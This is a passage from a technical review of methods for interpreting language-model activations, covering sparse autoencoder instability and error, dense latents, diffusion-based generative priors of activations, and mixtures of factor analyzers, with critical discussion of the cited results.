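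All these experiments used concepts that exclude one another, such as French horns and petrol pumps as the subjects of photographs. Bhalla and colleagues show that locations work badly when activations are sums of concepts. A location close to the sum of a temperature point and a weekday point represents that particular combination and is far from either manifold by itself. Covering every combination of ten temperatures and seven days would take 70 locations, whereas 17 directions could cover the temperatures and days separately. In their comparison on Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the five designs that use directions each explained 84% or more. Language model activations probably have some of the separate regions that suit locations and some of the additive structure that suits directions.

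### Unstable dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain this. The circle calculation supports their explanation when activations fill the circle evenly. The average loss is then 5% however the eight evenly spaced directions are rotated, so the rotation that training reaches depends on the starting point. The explanation fails if only seven points on the circle are in use. Rotating seven well-placed directions by half a step would raise the loss from zero to 19%, so training should settle on the same directions each time. By this reasoning, runs should differ in their latents for colours but not in those for weekdays.

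Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs. The SAEs' directions matched poorly, and so did their codes on random text, but their codes matched well on inputs from a single manifold. This fits the idea that SAEs share a geometry and divide it up differently, but it does not show that curvature makes the latents vary.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the variation by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations, differing only in their random starting points. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run's SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The directions of these unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller subspace than those of the stable ones, and that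 subspace was much the same in every run, although the individual directions within it differed.

So far this supports Bhalla and colleagues, but the subspace is flat and has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so it is very different from a circle in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with crowding alone, without any curves. They made artificial activations from 100 fixed directions, 20 of which lay in one plane, and those 20 were the ones that the SAEs failed to find consistently.

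Other results suggest causes of instability other than concepts such as colour and temperature. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word) for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Instability also depended heavily on the SAE's design, even when the activations, and so any curves in them, were the same. With about the same number of active latents, an SAE with an $\ell_1$ penalty had 0.3% unstable latents and the TopK SAE had 10%, although the $\ell_1$ version reconstructed less of the variance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about days or colours, most latents were unstable. There is good evidence that ambiguity about axes within a shared subspace is a cause of instability, but it remains a conjecture that curved concepts are a major source of this ambiguity.

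### Weak steering

Steering with a single SAE latent often works poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because pushing along one direction takes the activation off the curve. On the weekday circle, adding the Thursday direction at full strength to a Wednesday activation gives a point at an angle halfway between the two days but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Reaching Thursday would also require removing the Wednesday direction.

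In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that staying on the curve helps. They steered Llama-3.1-8B from one day to another along a fitted curve and along a straight line between the centroids. At each step they measured how far the output probabilities were from those the model produces without steering. Summed over the steps, this distance was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For months, letters and ages, the straight line's total was about 2.6 to 3 times the curve's. The probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line, as expected for a path through the middle of the ring.

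Wurgaft and colleagues compared a curve with a straight line between two averages, and Bhalla and colleagues moved between centroids they had computed with PCA. Both experiments show that a path through typical activations gives orderly outputs, but neither used a single SAE latent. Testing whether leaving the curve is the main reason individual latents steer badly would require making the same change of concept once with a single latent and once along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran their weekday experiments at layer 28, where Gupta and colleagues found smooth behaviour, and not at the early layers, where the same ring produced steps.

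## What a sparse code leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and replacing a language model's activations with the reconstructions makes its predictions worse. Widening the dictionary reduces the error, but Gao and colleagues found that the error levels off above zero as the number of latents grows. They guessed that activations contain some structure too dense for an SAE to learn. If so, a bigger SAE could learn more rare concepts and still miss this structure.

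### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error as an object in its own right. They used linear regression to find the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ comes closest, on average, to the error $e = x-\hat x$. This splits the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

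PCA on centred data has no nonlinear error, because it always drops the same directions and its error is $(I-UU^\top)x$. An SAE activates different latents for different inputs, so what it drops also varies. If an SAE tiles an evenly filled circle with eight directions, one active at a time, about 95% of its squared error is nonlinear. In general, because $x$ is a linear function of itself, the nonlinear error is (with its sign reversed) the part of the reconstruction that no linear function of $x$ can predict.

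Engels and his co-authors fitted the regressions for 329 existing SAEs on Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on Llama 3.1 8B, using 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 for testing. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, and less in SAEs with wider dictionaries or more active latents. Shrinkage alone does not explain this. These SAEs' reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so a small multiple of $x$ would predict some of the error. But if $Bx$ only corrected for shrinkage, it would point the same way as $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

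The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. For most SAEs, a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, $a^\top x$, explained 70% to 95% of the variance in $\lVert e\rVert^2$, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose that all features have perpendicular directions $y_i$ of length one, that each is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$, and that the SAE has failed to learn some of them. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missing features that are present. Taking $a = \sum s_iy_i$ over all the missing features gives

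$$a^\top x = \sum_{i\ \text{missing and present}} s_i^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 .$$

With directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and strengths that vary, the match becomes approximate.

### What remains in very wide SAEs

Engels and colleagues then followed the error as dictionaries grew from about 16,000 latents to a million, with about 60 active at a time, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The share of variance that an SAE with $m$ latents failed to explain was close to

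$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317},$$

while the nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 whatever the width. These two fits give the following breakdown, in percent of the activations' variance:

| Latents | Total error | Linear, falls with width | Linear, remains | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Unlimited | 18.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

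Using 64 times as many latents therefore reduces the error by about nine points, all from the linear part. The last row is an extrapolation. The nonlinear error stayed constant at middle layers, but at some other layers it fell a little with width. It also fell when more latents could be active at once. Wide and narrow SAEs did worst on mostly the same tokens.

To explain the table, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder, which could be noise or anything else that doesn't fit into a few directions. An SAE that has learned the $m$ most common features, imperfectly, makes an error with three sources:

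$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_iy_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \text{dense remainder} + \text{mistakes on learned features}.$$

They propose that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense remainder, and the nonlinear error mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. To test this, they treated SAE reconstructions as artificial activations with known composition, hid some of the latents, and added noise either to the activations (to simulate the dense remainder) or to the new reconstructions (to simulate mistakes). The two error estimates correlated strongly with the corresponding noise, at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed when they used sums of random vectors instead of SAE reconstructions. The interpretation therefore depends on real activations being structured much like SAE reconstructions, which is itself in doubt.

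Training new SAEs on each part of the error gave more direct evidence. They left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. A language model given descriptions of the latents predicted where they fire about five percentage points better for the linear part. Both differences are in the direction expected under the proposal, but they are small, which suggests that the nonlinear error still contains much learnable structure.

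The nonlinear error must come mostly from the dictionary itself or the limit on active latents, rather than from the encoder. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good code for each activation using the same dictionary and the same number of active latents. The total error fell slightly, but the nonlinear error only fell from 12.2% to 11.7%.

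To test how much the nonlinear error affects the model, Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B with its layer-20 activations replaced by reconstructions, then restored one part of the error at a time. They measured the *language-model loss*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Restoring each part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a little extra from the linear part. The nonlinear error thus affects the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, and making SAEs wider doesn't remove it.

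### Latents that are nearly always on

SAEs do represent some dense structure, but they use latents that are hardly sparse. In many SAEs, a fair number of latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. The examples that activate these latents most strongly have little in common, and some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to get rid of such latents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether these *dense latents*, which they define as active on more than 10% of tokens, are artefacts of training.

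To test whether the training procedure itself generates dense latents, researchers trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense latents. They then removed from every activation the component in the subspace spanned by those latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the procedure generated dense latents, the new SAE should have learned more of them, but it learned almost none. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many dense latents. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training made no difference, since the number of dense latents settled early and then stayed constant.

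The cause therefore lies in the activations. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title, because an SAE can capture structure in the activations that the network doesn't use. The control also matched the number of latents, but two sets of the same size can carry very different amounts of variance. A subspace in which many sparse features overlap might give the same result, and Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

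The geometry of the dense latents is easier to interpret. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, in both encoder and decoder. The same pairing appeared in GPT-2 small and in JumpReLU SAEs. Like the opposite latents in the circle example, such a pair works as one signed coordinate, much like a coordinate in a low-dimensional model. The SAE in effect contains a small low-dimensional model, and each of that model's coordinates takes up one of the few active latents whenever it is in use.

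This built-in model only partly matches PCA. One pair of dense latents aligned with the first principal component (cosine similarity above 0.75), but the others lay mostly outside the top five components, so they can't be explained as covering the directions with the most variance.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues examined the layers of Gemma 2 2B and found several functions for dense latents, which suggests that these latents are useful to the network.

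Some dense latents in the early layers track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others, found throughout the model, track its distance from the start of the text. The paragraph latents seem to follow real paragraphs, since they ignored line breaks that the researchers had inserted just for formatting. It makes sense for such signals to be always on, because predicting a full stop requires information about the token's rough position in the sentence. Another group of dense latents in the early layers distinguishes nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" or "in".

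The middle layers contain a stranger kind of latent, whose meaning seems to depend on the text. In one document, a pair of opposite latents at layer 12 switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one side of such a pair and had a second language model judge which side's topic the continuation resembled. The judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same document, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair acts as a register that holds whatever topic is current. The results would also fit a pair that tracks an abstract property nobody has managed to name. Either way, a fixed label such as "humans have flaws" would misdescribe these latents.

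In the last layers, dense latents mostly shape the output. At layer 25, about 20% of them raise or lower the probability that the next token begins with a certain letter. About 40% point partly into a *nullspace*, a set of directions that have almost no effect when the model converts the activation into word probabilities. These latents can still affect the prediction because the model rescales the activation to a standard length just before that conversion. A large component in the nullspace therefore shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less confident. Removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more concentrated, and the effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed.

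The evidence that these latents are not artefacts is good, because it includes effects on the model's output and the confidence of its predictions. But fewer than half of all dense latents have a known function.

### Modelling the distribution

Dense latents and nonlinear error both suggest that activations are not quite sparse sums, and the dense signals aren't just a few large principal components either. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions. Their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a *diffusion model*, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, in this case activations. They trained GLPs on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama 1B, and did the same for Llama 8B. Like an SAE, a GLP treats each token's activation separately.

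The training method is called flow matching. Let $z_0$ be an activation after rescaling each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector $\varepsilon$ of the same length as $z_0$, with independent standard normal entries.
2. Draw a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two: $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\varepsilon$. At $t=0$ this is the activation and at $t=1$ it is pure noise.
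3. Give the mixture and $t$ to a network, the denoiser, whose output $\hat u(z_t,t)$ estimates the velocity $\varepsilon - z_0$. This is the direction in which the mixture moves as $t$ grows.
4. Adjust the denoiser to reduce the squared error $\lVert \hat u(z_t,t) - (\varepsilon - z_0)\rVert^2$, called the *diffusion loss*.

Many combinations of activation and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the best the denoiser can do is output the average velocity over all of them, weighted by how likely they are. To generate an activation, one starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and moves towards $t=0$ in small steps:

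$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t'-t)\,\hat u(z_t,t), \qquad t' < t.$$

A one-dimensional example shows why generating an activation takes several steps. Suppose activations are always either $1$ or $-1$, equally often, and the mixture at $t=0.5$ is 0.5. It could be an activation of $1$ mixed with noise of 0, or $-1$ mixed with noise of 2. Noise of 2 is rarer, so the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of $1$. The average activation is then 0.76 and the best velocity is $-0.52$. A single step to $t=0$ gives 0.76, which is not a possible activation. A step half as long, to $t=0.25$, gives 0.63. The noise is now weak enough that the activation was almost certainly $1$, and the next step, to $t=0$, gives 1.00.

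### Noise as a bottleneck

A GLP generates activations and has no code to read, but it can also be used to reconstruct them. Luo and colleagues mix a real activation with an equal part of noise ($t=0.5$), then run 20 denoising steps down to $t=0$. The noise destroys detail, and the GLP fills in detail that is likely given what remains. The noise limits how much information about the original activation reaches the reconstruction, as the limit on active latents does in an SAE.

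They compared their largest GLPs with existing SAEs for the same layers:

| Measure | Network | SAE | GLP | For reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in language-model loss | Llama 8B | 0.1976 | 0.0513 | 0 (real activations) |
| Fréchet distance | Llama 1B | 1.99 | 0.53 | 0.22 (real against real) |
| Fréchet distance | Llama 8B | 6.91 | 5.93 | 2.60 (real against real) |
| AUC of a probe on one unit | Llama 8B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.82 (raw neurons) |

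The rise in loss is the model's loss when it runs on reconstructed activations minus its loss when it runs normally. Assuming natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1976 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 18% on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.0513 means that it falls by about 5%. Neither method was trained on activations from the version of Llama 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions, and both did somewhat worse on it, at 0.2224 and 0.0860. Luo and colleagues suspect that SAE reconstructions fall further outside the range of activations that the network normally produces, because SAEs give up accuracy for sparsity.

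The GLP's and the SAE's bottlenecks are not equally tight. The GLP receives each standardised coordinate mixed half and half with noise, which leaves at most half a bit of information about it, or at most 2,048 bits for all 4,096 coordinates. The SAE has 131,072 latents with 50 active. Specifying which ones are active takes about 636 bits, and their strengths take another 350 at 7 bits each, for a total of 986. The GLP may therefore receive up to twice as much information about each activation. Real coordinates are correlated, so the GLP's true figure is lower and could even be below the SAE's. The noise level is also a free choice. With less noise, the GLP's loss would approach zero, as an SAE's would with enough active latents. A fair test would vary the noise level and the number of active latents, and compare the losses at equal numbers of bits.

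The GLP for Llama 8B is also larger than the SAE, with 3.4 billion parameters compared to 1.0 billion, and it uses them 20 times per reconstruction. However, reconstruction is the SAE's main training objective, while the GLP was not trained to reconstruct anything.

### Realistic is not the same as accurate

The *Fréchet distance* measures how closely two sets of vectors resemble each other as sets. It uses only their means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$:

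$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

For this test the GLP generated 50,000 activations from pure noise, while the SAE reconstructed real ones. Luo and colleagues call this a more generous setting for the SAE, and it is in one way, since the SAE is given the activations it has to reproduce. But the measure also puts the SAE at a disadvantage. In the one-dimensional example, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.76 (an error of 0.42), although no real activation has that value. The realistic guess, $1$, has an expected error of 0.48. An SAE trained on squared error learns to make guesses like 0.76, so its reconstructions vary less than real activations, which raises the Fréchet distance. A generator, on the other hand, could score perfectly while ignoring its input, because the distance measures realism and not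 how much of a particular activation survives.

Model size also affects this comparison. The GLP that scored 0.53 on Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model, while the SAE has 0.1 billion. The smallest GLP, with 0.5 billion, scored 0.68, so most of the advantage remains without the largest model. On Llama 8B the gap is much smaller, and both methods are far from the score of 2.60 for real activations compared with each other.

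Matching the mean and covariance may not be enough. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) sampled artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones, which would score close to the ideal on Fréchet distance. They then passed both through the network's later layers. Real activations usually grew longer, while the artificial ones grew less or shrank. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this difference alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.983. They did not test activations from a GLP, which models far more than the covariance. Still, the result means that the rise in language-model loss is better evidence for the GLP than the Fréchet distance is, because the loss depends on how the network processes the reconstructions.

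### One unit per concept

Luo and colleagues also studied the hidden units of the GLP's denoiser. They call the values of these units, when the denoiser processes a lightly noised activation, *meta-neurons*. They compared meta-neurons with SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they picked the best single unit on validation data, fitted a probe to it and measured the AUC on test data. On Llama 8B, the average AUC was 0.76 for SAE latents, 0.77 for the coordinates of the activation itself, 0.82 for the neurons inside the layer and 0.87 for meta-neurons.

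The number of units doesn't explain these scores, though having more to choose from can produce a higher top score by luck. The SAE had 131,072 latents and the GLP had 98,304 meta-neurons, while the raw neurons that beat the SAE numbered only 14,336. The scores measure whether a concept is concentrated in one unit. When the probes could use all units at once, the GLP reached 0.94, the same as the raw activation, and the SAE reached 0.90. The GLP therefore adds no information about these concepts, and the SAE loses a little.

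*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) tested this reading on ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. In the larger of two ESM-2 models, the best meta-neuron beat the best SAE latent on 105 of 110 biological annotations. A probe combining up to 20 SAE latents matched the meta-neuron on 101 of those 105, so for these annotations the information was in the sparse code but spread over several latents. In the same model, single latents and single meta-neurons did about equally well on continuous properties of a whole protein, such as its charge.

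This spreading is a nuisance for anyone who reads latents one at a time, but the GLP's alternative also has a drawback. An SAE represents each activation as a sum of a few labelled directions plus an error, and anyone can check the sum. A meta-neuron is a unit deep in a network with billions of parameters, and its value doesn't show which part of the activation it accounts for. Luo and colleagues show that some meta-neurons have clear top examples, with baseball for one and disagreement for another, but a collection of such units does not describe an activation.

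### Correcting and flagging unusual activations

The noise-and-denoise procedure also works on activations that someone has altered. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B with 500 SAE directions and then denoised the steered activations. A language model graded the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the latent's description. At a given level of fluency, text produced with denoising expressed the concept more strongly. This provides the missing evidence that at least part of single latents' poor steering comes from pushing activations to values they don't normally take. The improvement grew with the amount of computation used to train the GLP, as did the probe scores. The diffusion loss fell predictably, halving its distance from an estimated floor with every 60-fold increase in computation.

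Denoising pulls activations towards what is typical, which is sometimes undesirable. Hinjos and Urcelay applied the correction without steering while a model rewrote parts of protein sequences over 30 rounds. The proteins ended up 1.8 standard deviations more hydrophobic than with the same rewriting and no correction, whether their initial hydrophobicity was high or low. A GLP's reconstruction may similarly replace an unusual property of an input with a common one and still look realistic.

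A model of typical activations should be able to recognise unusual ones. Luo and colleagues suggest, in a sentence on future work, that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual or OOD activations. In the closest later test, Hinjos and Urcelay steered protein activations with increasing strength, and the GLP's diffusion loss rose steadily from 0.87 to 1.74. One round of denoising brought it back to 0.94. However, steering had made these activations unusual. There appears to be no published test of whether the loss separates a language model's activations on familiar text from those on unfamiliar text.

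Results on images give reason for caution about using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar inputs. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that a diffusion model may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. Their detector adds a second signal, based on the sensitivity of the denoiser's internal features, and raises the average AUROC by about six points over the strongest earlier methods.

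## Regions with their own few dimensions

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of the distribution of activations that is much simpler than a GLP and has parts that people can inspect. The model divides activation space into thousands of regions and describes each activation by its region and ten coordinates within it. The choice of region resembles a very sparse code, and the coordinates resemble a small PCA that applies only inside that region.

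### The model

The model is a *mixture of factor analyzers*, which Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1996. Region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, its *centroid*, and a matrix $W_k$ with $R$ columns, its *loadings*. An activation from that region has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_R), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

The $R$ numbers in $z$ give the activation's position in a flat subspace through the centroid, and $W_k z$ is the corresponding offset from the centroid. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent across the activation's coordinates, so its covariance $\Psi$ is diagonal. All regions share the same $\Psi$. Activations from region $k$ therefore follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $C_k = W_kW_k^\top + \Psi$.

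The noise term is the main difference from running PCA inside each region. If one coordinate of the activation varies a lot independently of the others, PCA may use a component for it. A factor analyzer can treat that variation as noise and keep its $R$ coordinates for variation shared by many activation coordinates.

If a share $\pi_k$ of all activations comes from region $k$, the density over the whole space is

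$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k).$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log p(x)$ by gradient descent. The initial centroids come from K-means, an algorithm that groups points around $K$ centres. Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each region had $R=10$ coordinates, a compromise between detail and the resources needed for training. Each mixture was trained on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text.

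### Choosing a region

Given an activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from region $k$, which statisticians call the region's *responsibility*:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}.$$

The logarithm of the numerator is, up to a constant, $\log\pi_k - \tfrac12 D_k(x)^2 - \tfrac12\log\det C_k$, where $D_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance from region $k$. The most probable region is therefore not always the one with the nearest centroid. For example, a plane might contain two equally common regions, a wide one centred at $(0,0)$ with a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically, and a round one centred at $(8,0)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point $(5,0)$ is closer to the round region's centre, so k-means would assign it to that region. But it is three standard deviations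 from that centre and only one from the wide region's. After allowing for the wide region's lower peak density, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of the wide region.

The best estimate of the coordinates within region $k$ is

$$\hat z_k = \big(I_R + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k\big)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

When the loadings are perpendicular and the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, this amounts to projecting $x-\mu_k$ onto the region's subspace and shrinking the result a little. Along a loading of length $s$, the factor is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, so a loading with $s^2 = 9$ and noise with $\sigma^2=1$ keep 90% of the offset. The full reconstruction averages over regions:

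$$\hat x = \sum_k r_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k\hat z_k\big).$$

In practice one region usually dominates this sum, because small differences in fit add up over thousands of coordinates. If one region fits better by 0.01 in log density per coordinate, the odds in its favour exceed $10^{17}$ to 1 over Llama's 4,096 coordinates. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that mixtures reconstruct about as well when they keep only the most probable region as when they keep them all.

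The description therefore combines two codes. The responsibilities are nearly one-hot, with one entry close to 1 and the rest close to 0, and $\hat z_k$ is a low-dimensional code whose meaning depends on which entry is close to 1. Naming one of 32,000 regions takes 15 bits, and ten coordinates at 8 bits each take 80, for a total of 95 bits, against about 986 for the Llama 8B SAE in the comparison with GLPs. The mixture's dictionary is still large, since each region has a centroid and ten loadings, which gives 352,000 vectors in the largest mixtures.

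### Inside a region

One region in Llama covers the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centroid raises the probability of words that often follow "National", such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". One of the region's loadings favours "Register" and "Historic", another "League", "Football" and "Hockey", and a third "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". An activation's coordinates within the region therefore indicate what kind of national thing the text is about.

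A broader region covers genres of film and fiction. Its centroid favours "thriller", "horror", "sitcom" and "romance", and its loadings separate fantasy, television and spy stories.

These loadings make good illustrations but are not well-defined units. As in a linear autoencoder, training determines the subspace but not its axes, because $W_k$ and $W_kQ$ give the same covariance for any rotation $Q$. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the unit of meaning.

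GPT-5-mini sorted samples of regions into narrow ones, which cover a single word or pattern, and broad ones, which cover a theme. Most of Gemma's regions were narrow, and the share of narrow regions rose as the number of regions grew. Most of Llama's were broad, even with 32,000 regions. Loadings more often tracked form, such as capital letters or punctuation, in narrow regions and meaning in broad ones.

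A theme often extends over several regions. For each of 670 regions in the mixtures with 8,000, the same language model judged whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Neighbouring regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belong to a larger area for emotions. The mixture therefore covers a large or curved concept with several flat ten-dimensional pieces, where an SAE would use several single directions. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering known concepts, selects a single region for each concept, which may cover only part of a concept like emotion. To select it, the benchmark scores each of 9,000 regions by its average responsibility on inputs with the concept minus that on inputs without it.

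### Reconstruction

One region and ten coordinates usually reconstruct an activation less accurately than an SAE does. On Wikipedia text at layer 22 of Llama, the mean squared error per coordinate was 0.045 for the largest mixture and 0.038 for the SAE. At layer 6 of Gemma the errors were 0.800 and 0.592. Mixtures did better in two settings, although Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs did better in all of them. At layer 18 of Gemma the largest mixture was slightly ahead, with 4.477 against 4.595. At layer 8 of Llama all the mixtures had errors of 0.005 or less, against 0.023 for the SAE. Even replacing each activation with the nearest of 1,000 K-means centroids gave an error of only 0.007 there, which suggests a problem with that SAE or with how they applied it.

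The mixture can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, because its regions cover only the kinds of activation in its training data. Shafran and colleagues expect it to assign an unusual activation to the nearest available region and reconstruct it badly. The responsibilities always sum to 1, even when no region fits, so they can't be used to detect this. In the plane example, the point $(0,50)$ is 50 standard deviations from the wide region's centre, yet the odds in favour of that region exceed a trillion to one. The poor fit to both regions shows up only in the density $p(x)$ or the reconstruction error.

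### The interpretable share

To compare how readable the two descriptions are, Shafran and colleagues write a reconstruction as a sum of parts $v_i$ and compute the share of their total length that belongs to interpretable parts:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{interpretable}}\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The mixture has two parts, the centroid $\mu_k$ and the offset $W_k\hat z_k$, while an SAE has one part per active latent. Over 50 activations per method, the average share was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the SAEs.

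The two numbers come from different procedures. For each active SAE latent, a language model classified the latent's automatically written description on the public site Neuronpedia as relevant or irrelevant to the token in its context. For the offset, graduate students looked at the ten activations in the region with the most similar coordinates and the ten with the least similar. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a clear concept with the first ten that was weak or absent in the second ten.

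The students' task was easier to pass. An SAE latent passes only if a description written in advance fits the particular context, so a coherent latent with a poor description fails. An offset passes if the annotator can find any suitable concept after seeing the neighbours. The formula also favours the mixture, because a long centroid can dominate a sum of two parts. If the centroid is three times as long as the offset, an interpretable centroid guarantees a share of at least 0.75. Part of the centroid's length comes from the average activation, which is common to all inputs. An SAE can store that average in its bias $b$, which the formula leaves out.

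The 0.96 and 0.29 figures are therefore not on the same scale, so they don't show that mixtures are three times as interpretable. The SAE figure is still a practical warning that the published descriptions of active latents often don't fit the text at hand. Some gap would probably remain if both methods were tested the same way, since an SAE's description has dozens of parts that all need to make sense. One could measure that gap by applying the neighbour test to SAE latents too.

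### Finding the variable that matters

A less subjective test is whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a given variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. Two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, test this. In RAVEL, the variables are facts about an entity, such as a city's continent. In MCQA, the variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

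PCA, SAEs and the mixture each supply a set of vectors, and a mask trained on labelled examples selects the relevant ones. The table also includes the same kind of mask applied directly to the activation's coordinates, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant subspace from labelled examples. Scores are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Mask on coordinates | DAS |
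|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
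| Llama 3.1 8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture scores higher than the SAE in all eight rows, and higher than PCA in all but MCQA on Llama, where PCA scores 74.3 and the mixture 70.5. DAS scores well above every other method on MCQA.

These scores come from small mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own training data, not from the large mixtures. The small ones had 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and the reported scores are the best of several settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of the mixtures' lead over them may come from the difference in training data.

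The regions may contribute nothing on RAVEL, where a single factor analyzer, which has no regions to choose from, matched the mixture. With Gemma, the centroids without the offsets also matched it, so either half of the description was enough. On MCQA with Gemma, however, the full mixture reached 80%, while the centroids alone reached 39% and a single factor analyzer reached 35%.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables require local structure. This is doubtful because PCA, which has no regions, scored 77.9 on the same task. The single factor analyzer also has no regions, but it may have failed because it had too few coordinates (at most 50).

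### Steering towards a centroid

A centroid is a place in activation space, whereas an SAE latent is a direction. Shafran and colleagues therefore steer by moving part of the way to the centroid:

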